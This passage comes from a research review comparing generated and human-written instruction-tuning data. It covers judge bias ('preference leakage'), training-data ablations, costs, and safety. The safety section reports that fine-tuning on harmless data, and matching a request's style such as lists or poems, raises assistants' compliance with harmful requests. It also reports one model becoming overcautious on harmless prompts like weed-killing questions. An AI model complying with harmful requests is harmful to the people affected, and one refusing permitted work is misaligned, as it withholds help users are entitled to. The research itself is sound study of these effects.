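A judge could also favor a student that has learned to write like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name in February 2025. (They are not the group behind Humpback.) Preference leakage occurs when a judge's relation to the teacher inflates the student's score, compared with the score from an equally capable judge that has no such relation. The inflation comes from surface features, such as style or format, that the student picked up from the teacher. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relation between teacher and judge:

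- Same model: one model both writes the data and judges the student.
- Inheritance: developers made one model by fine-tuning the other or by training on its output.
- Same family: the two are different versions or sizes, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

To measure leakage, the researchers take two students with different teachers and have each teacher judge the same contest between them. Suppose each student wins 60 percent of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does. Each student's average is then 50 percent, and its win rate under its own teacher is 10 points higher, which is 20 percent of the average. Since this excess is 20 percent for both students, the preference leakage score is 20 percent.

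In general, let W(i, j) be the win rate of student i when the teacher of student j judges. Then

A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

score = ½ × [W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + ½ × [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i)

In one real case, GPT-4o's student won 55.1 percent of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, and 36.8 percent when Gemini was. The excess is 19.9 percent for GPT-4o's student and 16.9 percent for Gemini's, so the score is their average, 18.4 percent. When the students are about equally good, as here, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 percentage points.

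### The experiment

Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer all of them. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They avoided the assistant versions of these models because those might already have learned from other models' output. The fine-tuned students then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The researchers later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge.

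| Teachers, each also a judge | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The figures are averages over the two tests. Four of the six pairs have clearly positive scores with both students, and the other two are near zero. The GPT-4o and Gemini result also appeared in Chinese, with a different student. The size of that result is less certain than its direction, because rewording the judges' prompt raised the Mistral score on Arena-Hard from 28.7 to 38.7 percent.

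The next table uses the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varies how closely the judges are related to the teachers.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

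In the first of the two inheritance rows, a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's output wrote the training data for a new Mistral student, which GPT-4o then judged. The second row repeats this with Gemini in place of GPT-4o. Most of the effect remained, even though neither new student was trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's own answers.

The last row is the closest to the case of Vicuna, which learned from an earlier GPT model and was judged by GPT-4. This result suggests that leakage added little to Vicuna's score. However, the judges in that row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a weak judge could have a preference that its erratic verdicts hide.

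The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning gave the 23.6 percent above, while DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gave 5.2 percent. Li and colleagues relate this to evidence that preference training memorizes less of its data, but the set-up suggests a simpler reason, which is that the DPO student had none of the teacher's text to copy. It first trained on human-written data and then wrote its own pairs of answers, and the teacher only chose between them. Putting four of the teacher's examples in the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7 percent.

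### What are the judges responding to?

Developers often mix data from several sources, so Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's data with human-written examples or with answers from various other models. They kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the teacher's share from 10 to 70 percent. Leakage rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges don't seem to recognize their students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from a model trained on their data, they were right 41 to 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. A small classifier based on the language model BERT could still tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A judge can evidently respond to features of an answer without being able to identify the model that wrote it.

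To find out which features matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available, as a judge.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
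| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Style and format made more difference than wording, which supports the idea that judges reward a familiar manner. But the researchers report no neutral rewrite for comparison. Passing every answer through Qwen probably makes the two students sound more alike, whatever the instruction, so part of each drop in score may come from the rewriting itself. Also, in the two pairs that started with a substantial score, at least half of it remained.

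Some of the remainder may come from the content. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained students on answers from teachers that had picked up the opinions of different social groups in training. The answers were to ordinary task questions that didn't ask for opinions, but the students still took on their teachers' value preferences. A student could therefore score higher with a related judge because of what it recommends as well as how it writes.

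Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher on writing and programming. Smaller student models tended to show more leakage. Li and colleagues suspect that small models learn mainly the features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

### How much does the score prove?

The score compares the two judges with each other, not with human ratings. GPT-4o gave its student 55.1 percent of the wins, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8 percent, so the choice of judge can reverse the winner. People might agree with GPT-4o, in which case only Gemini would be biased, or with Gemini, or with neither.

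The score also cannot separate bias from an ordinary difference in taste. If one teacher prefers thorough answers and another prefers brief ones, each student will learn its teacher's preference, and each teacher will judge consistently by that preference. A user who likes thorough answers would agree with the first teacher. The score becomes misleading when a developer presents it as a measure of general quality.

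A score near zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair either. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama both rate answers with bulleted lists more highly, and both of their students have learned to write them. The judges would agree about the two students, so the score would be zero, but both judges might still overrate either student against a model that writes good plain paragraphs.

Li and colleagues also had three human annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against the annotators' verdicts, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This is better evidence that at least some of the judges were biased, but with only 100 questions, a win rate can be off by about ten points in either direction.

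Li and colleagues' evidence from real leaderboards is weaker. They compared the ranks of about 40 models on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges, with their ranks on Chatbot Arena, where people judge. Three versions of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, and the GPT-4 model that serves as the judge ranked one place higher. The paper calls this a substantial impact, but the Vicuna models gained only four places in total. Correcting for response length alone moved some models on AlpacaEval 2 by 10 to 20 places.

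### A near-replication

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of coaching for dental hygiene students. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, IBM's Granite 4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then scored each trained model's answers on seven criteria, such as correctness and safety.

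If Claude favors students trained on its data, the scores it gives them should rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as they train on more of that data. Two students and seven criteria gave 14 tests of this prediction. The relative scores clearly moved in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in six. No criterion showed the predicted change for both students. The researchers conclude that their evidence doesn't support a bias toward the source of the data.

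That result counts against a large and universal effect, but it doesn't refute the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a newer version of the teacher, and Li and colleagues found much less leakage when the judge was related to the teacher than when it was the teacher itself. No student learned from a different teacher, so the test depended on comparing different amounts of data. The first 1,000 examples may already have been enough to teach Claude's style. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an unusual judge. It flagged made-up information in 39 percent of the Qwen student's answers, compared with 4.5 to 20 percent for the other four judges.

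### Does agreement with people answer the objection?

One argument for model judges is that they usually reach the same verdicts as people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85 percent of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, and including them lowers the figures to 66 and 63 percent.

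Rankings also tend to stay the same when the judge changes. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges to rank the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large even ranked GPT-4 above themselves.

Such agreement is most reassuring when the models differ a lot. GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100 percent of the time when the models were very unequal, but only about 70 percent of the time when they were close, and developers often need to compare close models. Awuni and colleagues note that their average family effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The family effect and the leaderboard gaps are different quantities, so this comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

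A model judge's agreement with people is also less helpful when the same features of an answer sway both. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that answer length correlated strongly with the win rate on MT-Bench, whether the judges were human experts or GPT-4. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fake references and rich formatting influence both human and model judges. In the study of ChatGPT imitators, crowd workers also missed errors in confident, well-organized answers.

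An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how much style can raise a model's score. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations and had GPT-4 grade it on MT-Bench.

| Training data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations (4.8 million tokens) | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| All conversations (370 million tokens) | 6.00 | 47.1 |

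The 3,000 conversations produced nearly all of the gain in GPT-4's ratings but only about a sixth of the gain on the MMLU exam. Zheng and colleagues say that such a small set teaches a style that GPT-4 rates highly, and that people roughly agree with those ratings. A model judge that agrees with people therefore predicts well what people will like, but a different test is needed to check whether the answers are correct.

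### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to either the teacher or the student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a distillation study, used judges from Google, Nvidia and Mistral for this reason. The judges compared each output with the source article and never with the teacher's version, a comparison that would have directly rewarded imitation.

Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so it isn't always possible to know which models are unrelated. A judge from another company may have learned from the same teacher as the model it evaluates, and Li and colleagues found almost as much leakage through inheritance as when the teacher judged its own student. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns for similar reasons that agreement between a judge and a model isn't necessarily independent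 confirmation.

**Panels.** A panel of judges from different companies dilutes the influence of any one relation. If one judge out of nine favors its student by 18 points and the rest are neutral, the panel's average shifts by only two. *CoEval* (2026) found that dropping every judge from the tested model's own vendor moved no score by more than 0.016 and left all the rankings unchanged. But panels help much less with errors that the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

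k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. On a similar dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli measured errors on questions with a majority answer, not favoritism toward students, but a taste for lists or a confident tone could spread through a panel in the same way.

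Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's bias by calibrating its judgments afterward, using comparisons that people had already labeled. They measured error bias, the difference between two error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly picks the related model in 30 of 100 comparisons where people prefer the rival's answer, and wrongly picks the rival in 12 of another 100 where people prefer the related model's. The error bias is 30 − 12 = 18 points. Zero would mean that the two error rates are equal.

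| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It needs a separate set of labeled comparisons, so it reduces the need for human judgment without removing it. The study also describes its test pairs inconsistently. One passage says they include an answer by a student of GPT-4, and another says they compare GPT-4 with its student, so the improvement may concern self-preference as well as leakage. Length correction is a similar but narrower remedy. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features to their regression, but that works only for features someone has thought to measure.

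When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can often check it, so the judge model's preferences don't affect the result. If a model has to do the grading, giving it a correct solution helps. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then included that solution in the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

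**Expert raters.** Advice, explanations and long reports have no answer key, so someone who knows the subject has to check them. Experts cost more and don't always agree. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators trained in language technology, who agreed on 66.5 percent of the pairs. Experts can also defer to the model they are supposed to check. When Zheng and colleagues showed voters GPT-4's reasoning in cases where it had disagreed with them, the voters were willing to change their choice 34 percent of the time. DeShong and colleagues have not yet carried out the expert stage of their evaluation, but they plan to have the experts grade without seeing the models' scores.

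## How does generated data compare with human-written demonstrations?

Comparisons of human and generated data also rely heavily on model judges, and many of them run together the questions of who should write the instructions and who should write the responses. A person or a model can do either job:

| | A person wrote the response | A model wrote the response |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the instruction | OpenAssistant, Dolly, most of LIMA | ShareGPT, WildChat |
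| A model wrote the instruction | Humpback's web pairs, LongForm's web pairs | Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, Magpie |

(WildChat is a public collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models.)

Alpaca and OpenAssistant differ in both who wrote the instructions and who wrote the responses, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A clean test changes one writer and keeps everything else the same. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) came close to this for instructions, and *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) did it for responses. The table adds three comparisons from projects in earlier sections. The percentages are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

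| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Base model | Examples | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Instructions: Magpie's → real users' | Gemma 2 27B wrote the responses | Llama 3.1 8B | 200,000 | GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench 5.82 → 6.50 |
| Ma and colleagues | Instructions: Magpie's → real users' | Llama 3.1 405B wrote the responses | Llama 3.1 8B | 49,052 | GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench 5.61 → 6.20 |
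| Jiang and colleagues | Instructions: Magpie's → a partly human mix | GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses | Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | GPT-4 models, and a program for IFEval | Average of four tests 30.0 → 31.3 |
| Feuer and Hegde | Responses: worst → best of six models | WildChat users wrote the prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | 250,000 | GPT-4o-mini | 13.4% → 41.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | Responses: Llama 3 70B's → GPT-4o's | Expert-level generated instructions | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | GPT-4o | 14.6% → 31.0% |
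| Nguyen and colleagues | Responses: web passages → a model's rewrites | Llama 2 wrote the instructions | Llama 2 70B | 51,200 | A GPT-4 model | 16.7% → 16.7% |

Models wrote all the responses in the first five rows. Only the last row compares human text with a model's, and that human text comes from web pages that weren't written to answer instructions. None of these studies had skilled people and a strong model answer the same instructions, which would be the most direct way to compare human demonstrations with generated ones.

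### Who should write the instructions?

In March 2025, Ma and colleagues published a study of whether human instructions were still useful. At the time, Magpie, a dataset written entirely by an AI assistant, had the best results of any public dataset. After removing duplicates and conversations flagged as toxic, they took about 454,000 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with 25 chatbots. They discarded the chatbots' answers and had two open-weight models write new ones. GPT-4 Turbo then scored four student models on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench.

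| Base model | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama 3.1 405B's responses | Human instructions, Gemma 2 27B's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

With Llama's responses, three of the four students did better when trained on human instructions. But this comparison favors the human instructions, because Magpie's responses came from the smaller Llama 3.1 70B and its dataset is a third smaller. The first two rows of the earlier table compare results for one student without either difference, and it still scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher with human instructions.

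Even those comparisons weren't quite equal. The researchers shrank their dataset by having a model rate the responses and keeping the highest-rated 11 percent, or 49,052 examples. Magpie's developers also filtered their data, but stricter selection may account for part of the gap.

Only OLMo 2 did better with Magpie. Ma and colleagues point out that this version of Magpie contains longer conversations, while their own examples have one turn each. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the OLMo student trained on human instructions scored 7.50, compared with 7.16 for the one trained on Magpie. On the second turn, it scored only 5.39, compared with 6.50. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the other three students trained on human instructions also saw only single-turn examples and still outscored their Magpie counterparts on both turns.

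Jiang and colleagues' results are less favorable to human instructions. Their mix of instructions came from datasets with varying amounts of human work, including Alpaca. The mix's small lead over Magpie came almost entirely from IFEval, which tests whether responses meet checkable requirements. Magpie's instructions scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, 32.6 to 30.4 percent. Web Reconstruction's instructions, which were all generated, beat both sets. So how a model generates instructions matters, as well as whether a model generates them.

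Real users' requests may have the advantage of being harder than generated ones. For the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a team at the chipmaker Nvidia had the assistant Mixtral 8x7B answer both generated prompts and prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and used a reward model to rate the answers for helpfulness. The answers to the generated prompts scored higher on average, and the team concluded that users' prompts are harder. But users also write vague and garbled requests, which would lower the ratings without making the prompts better training material.

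Hard instructions may also help only if the model writing the responses can handle them. Yin and colleagues credited PiKa's success to its hard instructions, but when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o as the response writer, the student's win rate fell to 14.6 percent. That is slightly below the 15.4 percent for a student trained on a subset of Magpie-Pro, for which the same Llama model wrote both the responses and the much easier instructions.

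### Who should write the responses?

Changing the response writer usually made more difference than changing the instructions. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the LMSYS conversations with their original answers. Even when a model picked the best available answer to each instruction, the student scored 4.15 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.82 after Llama 3.1 405B wrote new answers. That 2.7-point gain is about four times what human instructions added in the matched comparisons, but it exaggerates the usual effect because the old answers dated from 2023 and some came from weak chatbots. Jiang and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Replacing Llama 3 70B's answers to Magpie's instructions with GPT-4o-mini's raised the average from 24.2 to 30.0, while replacing the instructions with the partly human mix added only 1.3.

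Feuer and Hegde had more than 50 open-weight models answer prompts from WildChat, then trained student models on the answers from six of them. The student of Command R+, the largest of the six teachers at 104 billion parameters, scored worst on AlpacaEval 2. A teacher that wrote good responses mostly improved the scores that depend on a judge. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed with the teacher, ranging from 29 to 33 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

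The students didn't reliably inherit their teachers' particular strengths either. When two of the teachers were compared on six benchmarks, the better teacher also had the better student on only three, which is no better than chance. Mixing several models' answers didn't help, because the result was close to the average of the results from using each model's answers separately.

None of this shows that models answer better than people. In the last row of the table, a model's rewrites did no better than the original web passages. The rest of the evidence on human responses comes from comparing whole datasets, which differ in their instructions as well as their responses.

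### How quickly do scores rise with more data?

Li and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in the Humpback study. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of data from eight sources and had GPT-4 compare each student's answers with text-davinci-003's. For each source, they fitted the line

w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate in percentage points and N is the number of examples. C sets the height of the line, and α, the scaling coefficient, is its slope. If log is the natural logarithm, which Li and colleagues don't specify, ten times as much data adds 2.3α points.

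| Data | Who wrote the responses | α | Points from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Web writers and OpenAssistant volunteers | 6.95 | 16.0 |
| WizardLM | OpenAI's models | 5.69 | 13.1 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's responses | GPT-4 | 5.40 | 12.4 |
| Vicuna | OpenAI's models | 4.53 | 10.4 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 4.43 | 10.2 |
| LIMA | Online communities and hired or in-house writers | 2.86 | 6.6 |
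| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 | 4.6 |
| FLAN v2 | Mostly older academic datasets | 0.22 | 0.5 |

Human-written responses rank both first and near the bottom, with distilled data spread between them, so the ranking doesn't divide by whether people or models wrote the responses. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Alpaca, which use the same instructions. The version with GPT-4's responses has nearly three times the slope of the version with text-davinci-003's.

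A dataset with a low slope α can still produce the better student at a given size if its C is high enough. LIMA's line is based on at most 1,000 examples, so it is weak evidence of how well 10,000 equally careful ones would work. Alpaca is at a particular disadvantage because its teacher, text-davinci-003, was also its opponent. A student that copied text-davinci-003 perfectly would win only half the time. The evaluation also didn't correct GPT-4's verdicts for length, which probably helped the sources with longer answers.

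More human data doesn't always produce a better model. Li and colleagues list two 33-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained on OpenAssistant data. One trained on 161,000 examples and had a win rate of 55.0 percent, while Guanaco trained on 9,000 and had a win rate of 66.0 percent. Their training methods may also have differed.

A single number per dataset also doesn't show how results differ between tasks. *How Far Can Camels Go?* compared twelve public datasets, some human-written and some generated, and found that none was best on every test. Its models are now out of date, but its conclusion shaped later practice, and developers now choose different data for different skills and mix them.

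### What do developers actually use?

Published training recipes have moved far toward generated data. Nvidia generated more than 98 percent of the data for Nemotron-4's supervised and preference fine-tuning. It counts only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for each. That count seems to leave out older human work, because the training mix also included existing datasets such as FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Real users also wrote some of the prompts.

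*Tulu 3* (2024), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists every source in its SFT data:

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personas: GPT-4o wrote the prompts, GPT-4o or Claude the responses | 284,919 | 30% |
| WildChat: users wrote the prompts, GPT-4 the responses | 100,000 | 11% |
| FLAN v2 (academic tasks) and Aya (volunteers in many languages) | 189,982 | 20% |
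| OpenAssistant, No Robots and the team's own examples: people wrote both parts | 16,872 | 2% |
| Other mathematics, code, science, table and safety data | 347,571 | 37% |

Demonstrations that people wrote specifically for a general assistant make up less than 2 percent of the data. The team kept existing responses written by people or by leading models such as GPT-4o, and replaced responses from weaker models with new ones from GPT-4o.

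A recipe shows what developers chose, and they choose for many reasons. The Tulu team excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations, and Nvidia picked Mixtral to write prompts partly for its permissive license. To learn what worked, developers have to run an ablation, in which they remove one part of the data, train again and compare the results. The Tulu team did this with Llama 3.1 8B:

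| Training data | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 |

Both drops in the average are larger than the 0.3 points by which it varied between training runs. Real users' prompts helped most in open conversation, which a GPT-4 model judged. The generated persona data helped most on IFEval, but the team wrote the seeds for that data from the 25 types of requirement that IFEval tests, so the models had trained on similar tasks. *Tulu 3* reports that GSM8K scores fell without the persona data, but its table shows a slight rise.

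The ablation shows that both parts helped. It does not show that users write better prompts than GPT-4o, because removing WildChat also removed 100,000 of GPT-4's responses, which the team did not replace.

Later recipes continue in this direction. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the same institute collected prompts from open datasets and replaced the original responses with long reasoning traces written by models. For the version that answers without such traces, it kept WildChat's prompts but replaced the old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with GPT-4.1's.

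*Motif 3* (2026) describes SFT data taken mainly from Nvidia's newer Nemotron datasets. To improve the examples of multistep work with tools, the developers first trained a preliminary model and found the decisions that made its attempts fail. They then generated similar situations with corrected actions and trained the final model from the base model on all the data. The new examples were based on the preliminary model's own mistakes, which neither users nor human writers could have supplied directly.

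*It's All Training* goes furthest by using a generated corpus for pretraining itself. For an ablation, the researchers trained two more copies of a 600-million-parameter model, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents, then fine-tuned both on about 140,000 conversations and exam questions. The model trained on the generated corpus still scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that generated text works better than ordinary documents for pretraining a model of that size. The ablation doesn't compare generated text with human demonstrations, which nobody has written in anything close to the quantity pretraining requires.

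### What does an example cost?

Generated examples cost about a thousandth as much as human-written ones. Web Reconstruction's examples cost about 0.04 cents each, while Honovich and colleagues estimated that a human-written example costs at least 50 cents. Examples written by experts cost far more. If a tax lawyer charges $200 an hour and needs half an hour to write a careful answer, one example costs $100.

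The price of an improvement matters more than the price per example. The scaling line gives a rough estimate. Gaining 10 points requires multiplying the data by e^(10/α), which is 9.6 times for OpenAssistant and 152 times for Alpaca. Starting from 1,000 examples, a developer would need 8,600 more like OpenAssistant's, for about $4,300 at 50 cents each, or 151,000 more like Alpaca's, for about $1,500 at one cent each. The generated data is cheaper by this estimate, even though its slope is the second worst in the table. But the calculation extends Alpaca's line to almost three times the size of the real dataset, and the slope could well flatten before then.

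The low price of generated data also leaves out the human work that went into training the teacher model. Human instructions can be cheap too. Ma and colleagues' 454,000 instructions cost them nothing to write, since people had typed them while using a chatbot for their own purposes. Writing answers is the expensive part of human data, and the part models now do most cheaply. Pairing users' instructions with a model's answers therefore keeps much of the human contribution at little extra cost. The main obstacle is getting the instructions. A company with a popular chatbot has a steady supply, while other developers depend on what users have agreed to share.

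### Where do people still add most?

The experimental evidence is strongest for real users' needs, and it comes from studies by Ma and colleagues and the Tulu team. The case for expert knowledge and unusual requests relies more on examples.

GPT-4o rated the quality of PiKa's examples at 9.57 out of 10 on average. One of the two examples that the study prints in full asks about whale research in the Southern Ocean and Japan's whaling. The answer is long, orderly and confident, but it wrongly calls minke whales endangered. It also describes Japan's scientific whaling there as ongoing and as something to stop through the International Whaling Commission, although Japan ended it and left the commission in 2019. A specialist would have noticed both errors. Because GPT-4o also wrote the data, it probably lacked the knowledge to catch such errors when rating it.

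Generated data is also weak at teaching knowledge of a particular country. Ma and colleagues translated their instructions into Japanese and had Gemma 2 27B answer them. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this data scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, compared with 4.65 for Meta's own assistant. The training helped with writing, role-play and science, but much less with the humanities questions, which covered subjects such as Japanese history, finance and manners. Further pretraining on Japanese text helped with those. Translated instructions also reflect the interests of the people who wrote the originals, so they may miss what Japanese users would ask.

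A few human-written examples can help a lot with unusual requests, because a model can use them to generate more. Nvidia's team wrote some examples of requests that a model can't fulfill alone, such as those that need internet access, and had a model generate many more, along with suitable refusals. The Tulu team wrote one or two examples for each type of checkable requirement, 33 in all, and GPT-4o turned them into 29,980 training examples. For 24 prompts, the team wrote the responses by hand and repeated each example ten times in the training data.

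## Does generated data make an assistant safe and honest?

Most scores in these comparisons measure how well a model does what users ask. A safe assistant also has to refuse some requests, and an honest one has to avoid stating things it doesn't know. Training a model only to carry out instructions makes it more helpful, but it will then carry out harmful requests, such as writing a scam email, as readily as harmless ones. By contrast, Dromedary's principles made it more harmless but hardly more helpful.

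### Students that never learned to refuse

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 Alpaca examples and gave it malicious instructions. They read the first 50 replies and found 44 unsafe. Alpaca's data contains few refusals, so the model had little chance to learn when to refuse. It tended to answer safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still argue for such a claim if instructed to.

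The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which paired harmful requests with replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 made the model much safer without lowering its scores for helpfulness or general ability. With 2,000, it became too cautious and mishandled more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds. Examples that phrased harmful requests as questions gave less protection against requests phrased as instructions.

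A student model can also learn to refuse requests from its teacher's outputs. Vicuna declined some harmful requests, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's refusals in the ShareGPT conversations used as training data.

### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

LLaMA had no safety training, but fine-tuning can also weaken assistants that do. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took assistants that refused nearly all of 330 harmful requests and trained them on harmless data. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of requests that got an answer GPT-4 judged fully harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat.

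*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test on newer assistants, using 2,134 harmful requests and a version of Alpaca with GPT-4o's responses. The table shows the change in compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

| Assistant | Study | After Dolly | After Alpaca |
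|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | +19.4 | +26.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Qi and colleagues | +11.5 | +15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Xiao and colleagues | +29.5 | +17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Xiao and colleagues | +41.6 | +4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Xiao and colleagues | +33.8 | −0.3 |

Databricks employees wrote the Dolly dataset, and it did at least as much damage as Alpaca in the newer tests, so the problem isn't specific to generated data. However, the newer assistants also went through Dolly more times than they went through Alpaca. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that practice in being helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

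Xiao and colleagues found evidence for another cause, the style of the request. They took harmful requests, such as "create a list of" followed by a dangerous subject, and removed the words that specified the style. Of 36 assistants, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the subject alone. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples that all asked for lists or all asked for poems. Compliance with harmful requests rose most when they had the same style as the training data. The model had apparently learned to associate that style with requests it should fulfill.

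If so, safety examples should work best when they share the style of the other training data. After training on 10,000 requests for poems, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests for poems rose by 39.4 points. Including 50 ordinary safety examples reduced the rise to 16.6 points, and with 50 safety examples in poem style, compliance was 1.5 points lower than before training. On Dolly and Alpaca, whose styles are more varied, ordinary safety examples worked nearly as well as style-matched ones. In the 2023 study, by contrast, adding up to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca never brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate below 19.7 percent.

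Models trained on the outputs of reasoning models have a mixed safety record, which a single score would hide. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), they wrote toxic text in response to harmless prompts slightly more often than ordinary assistants (20.3 against 17.7 percent) and expressed stereotypes about twice as often (10.5 against 4.9 percent), but they protected private information better.

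### Learning to guess from a better-informed teacher

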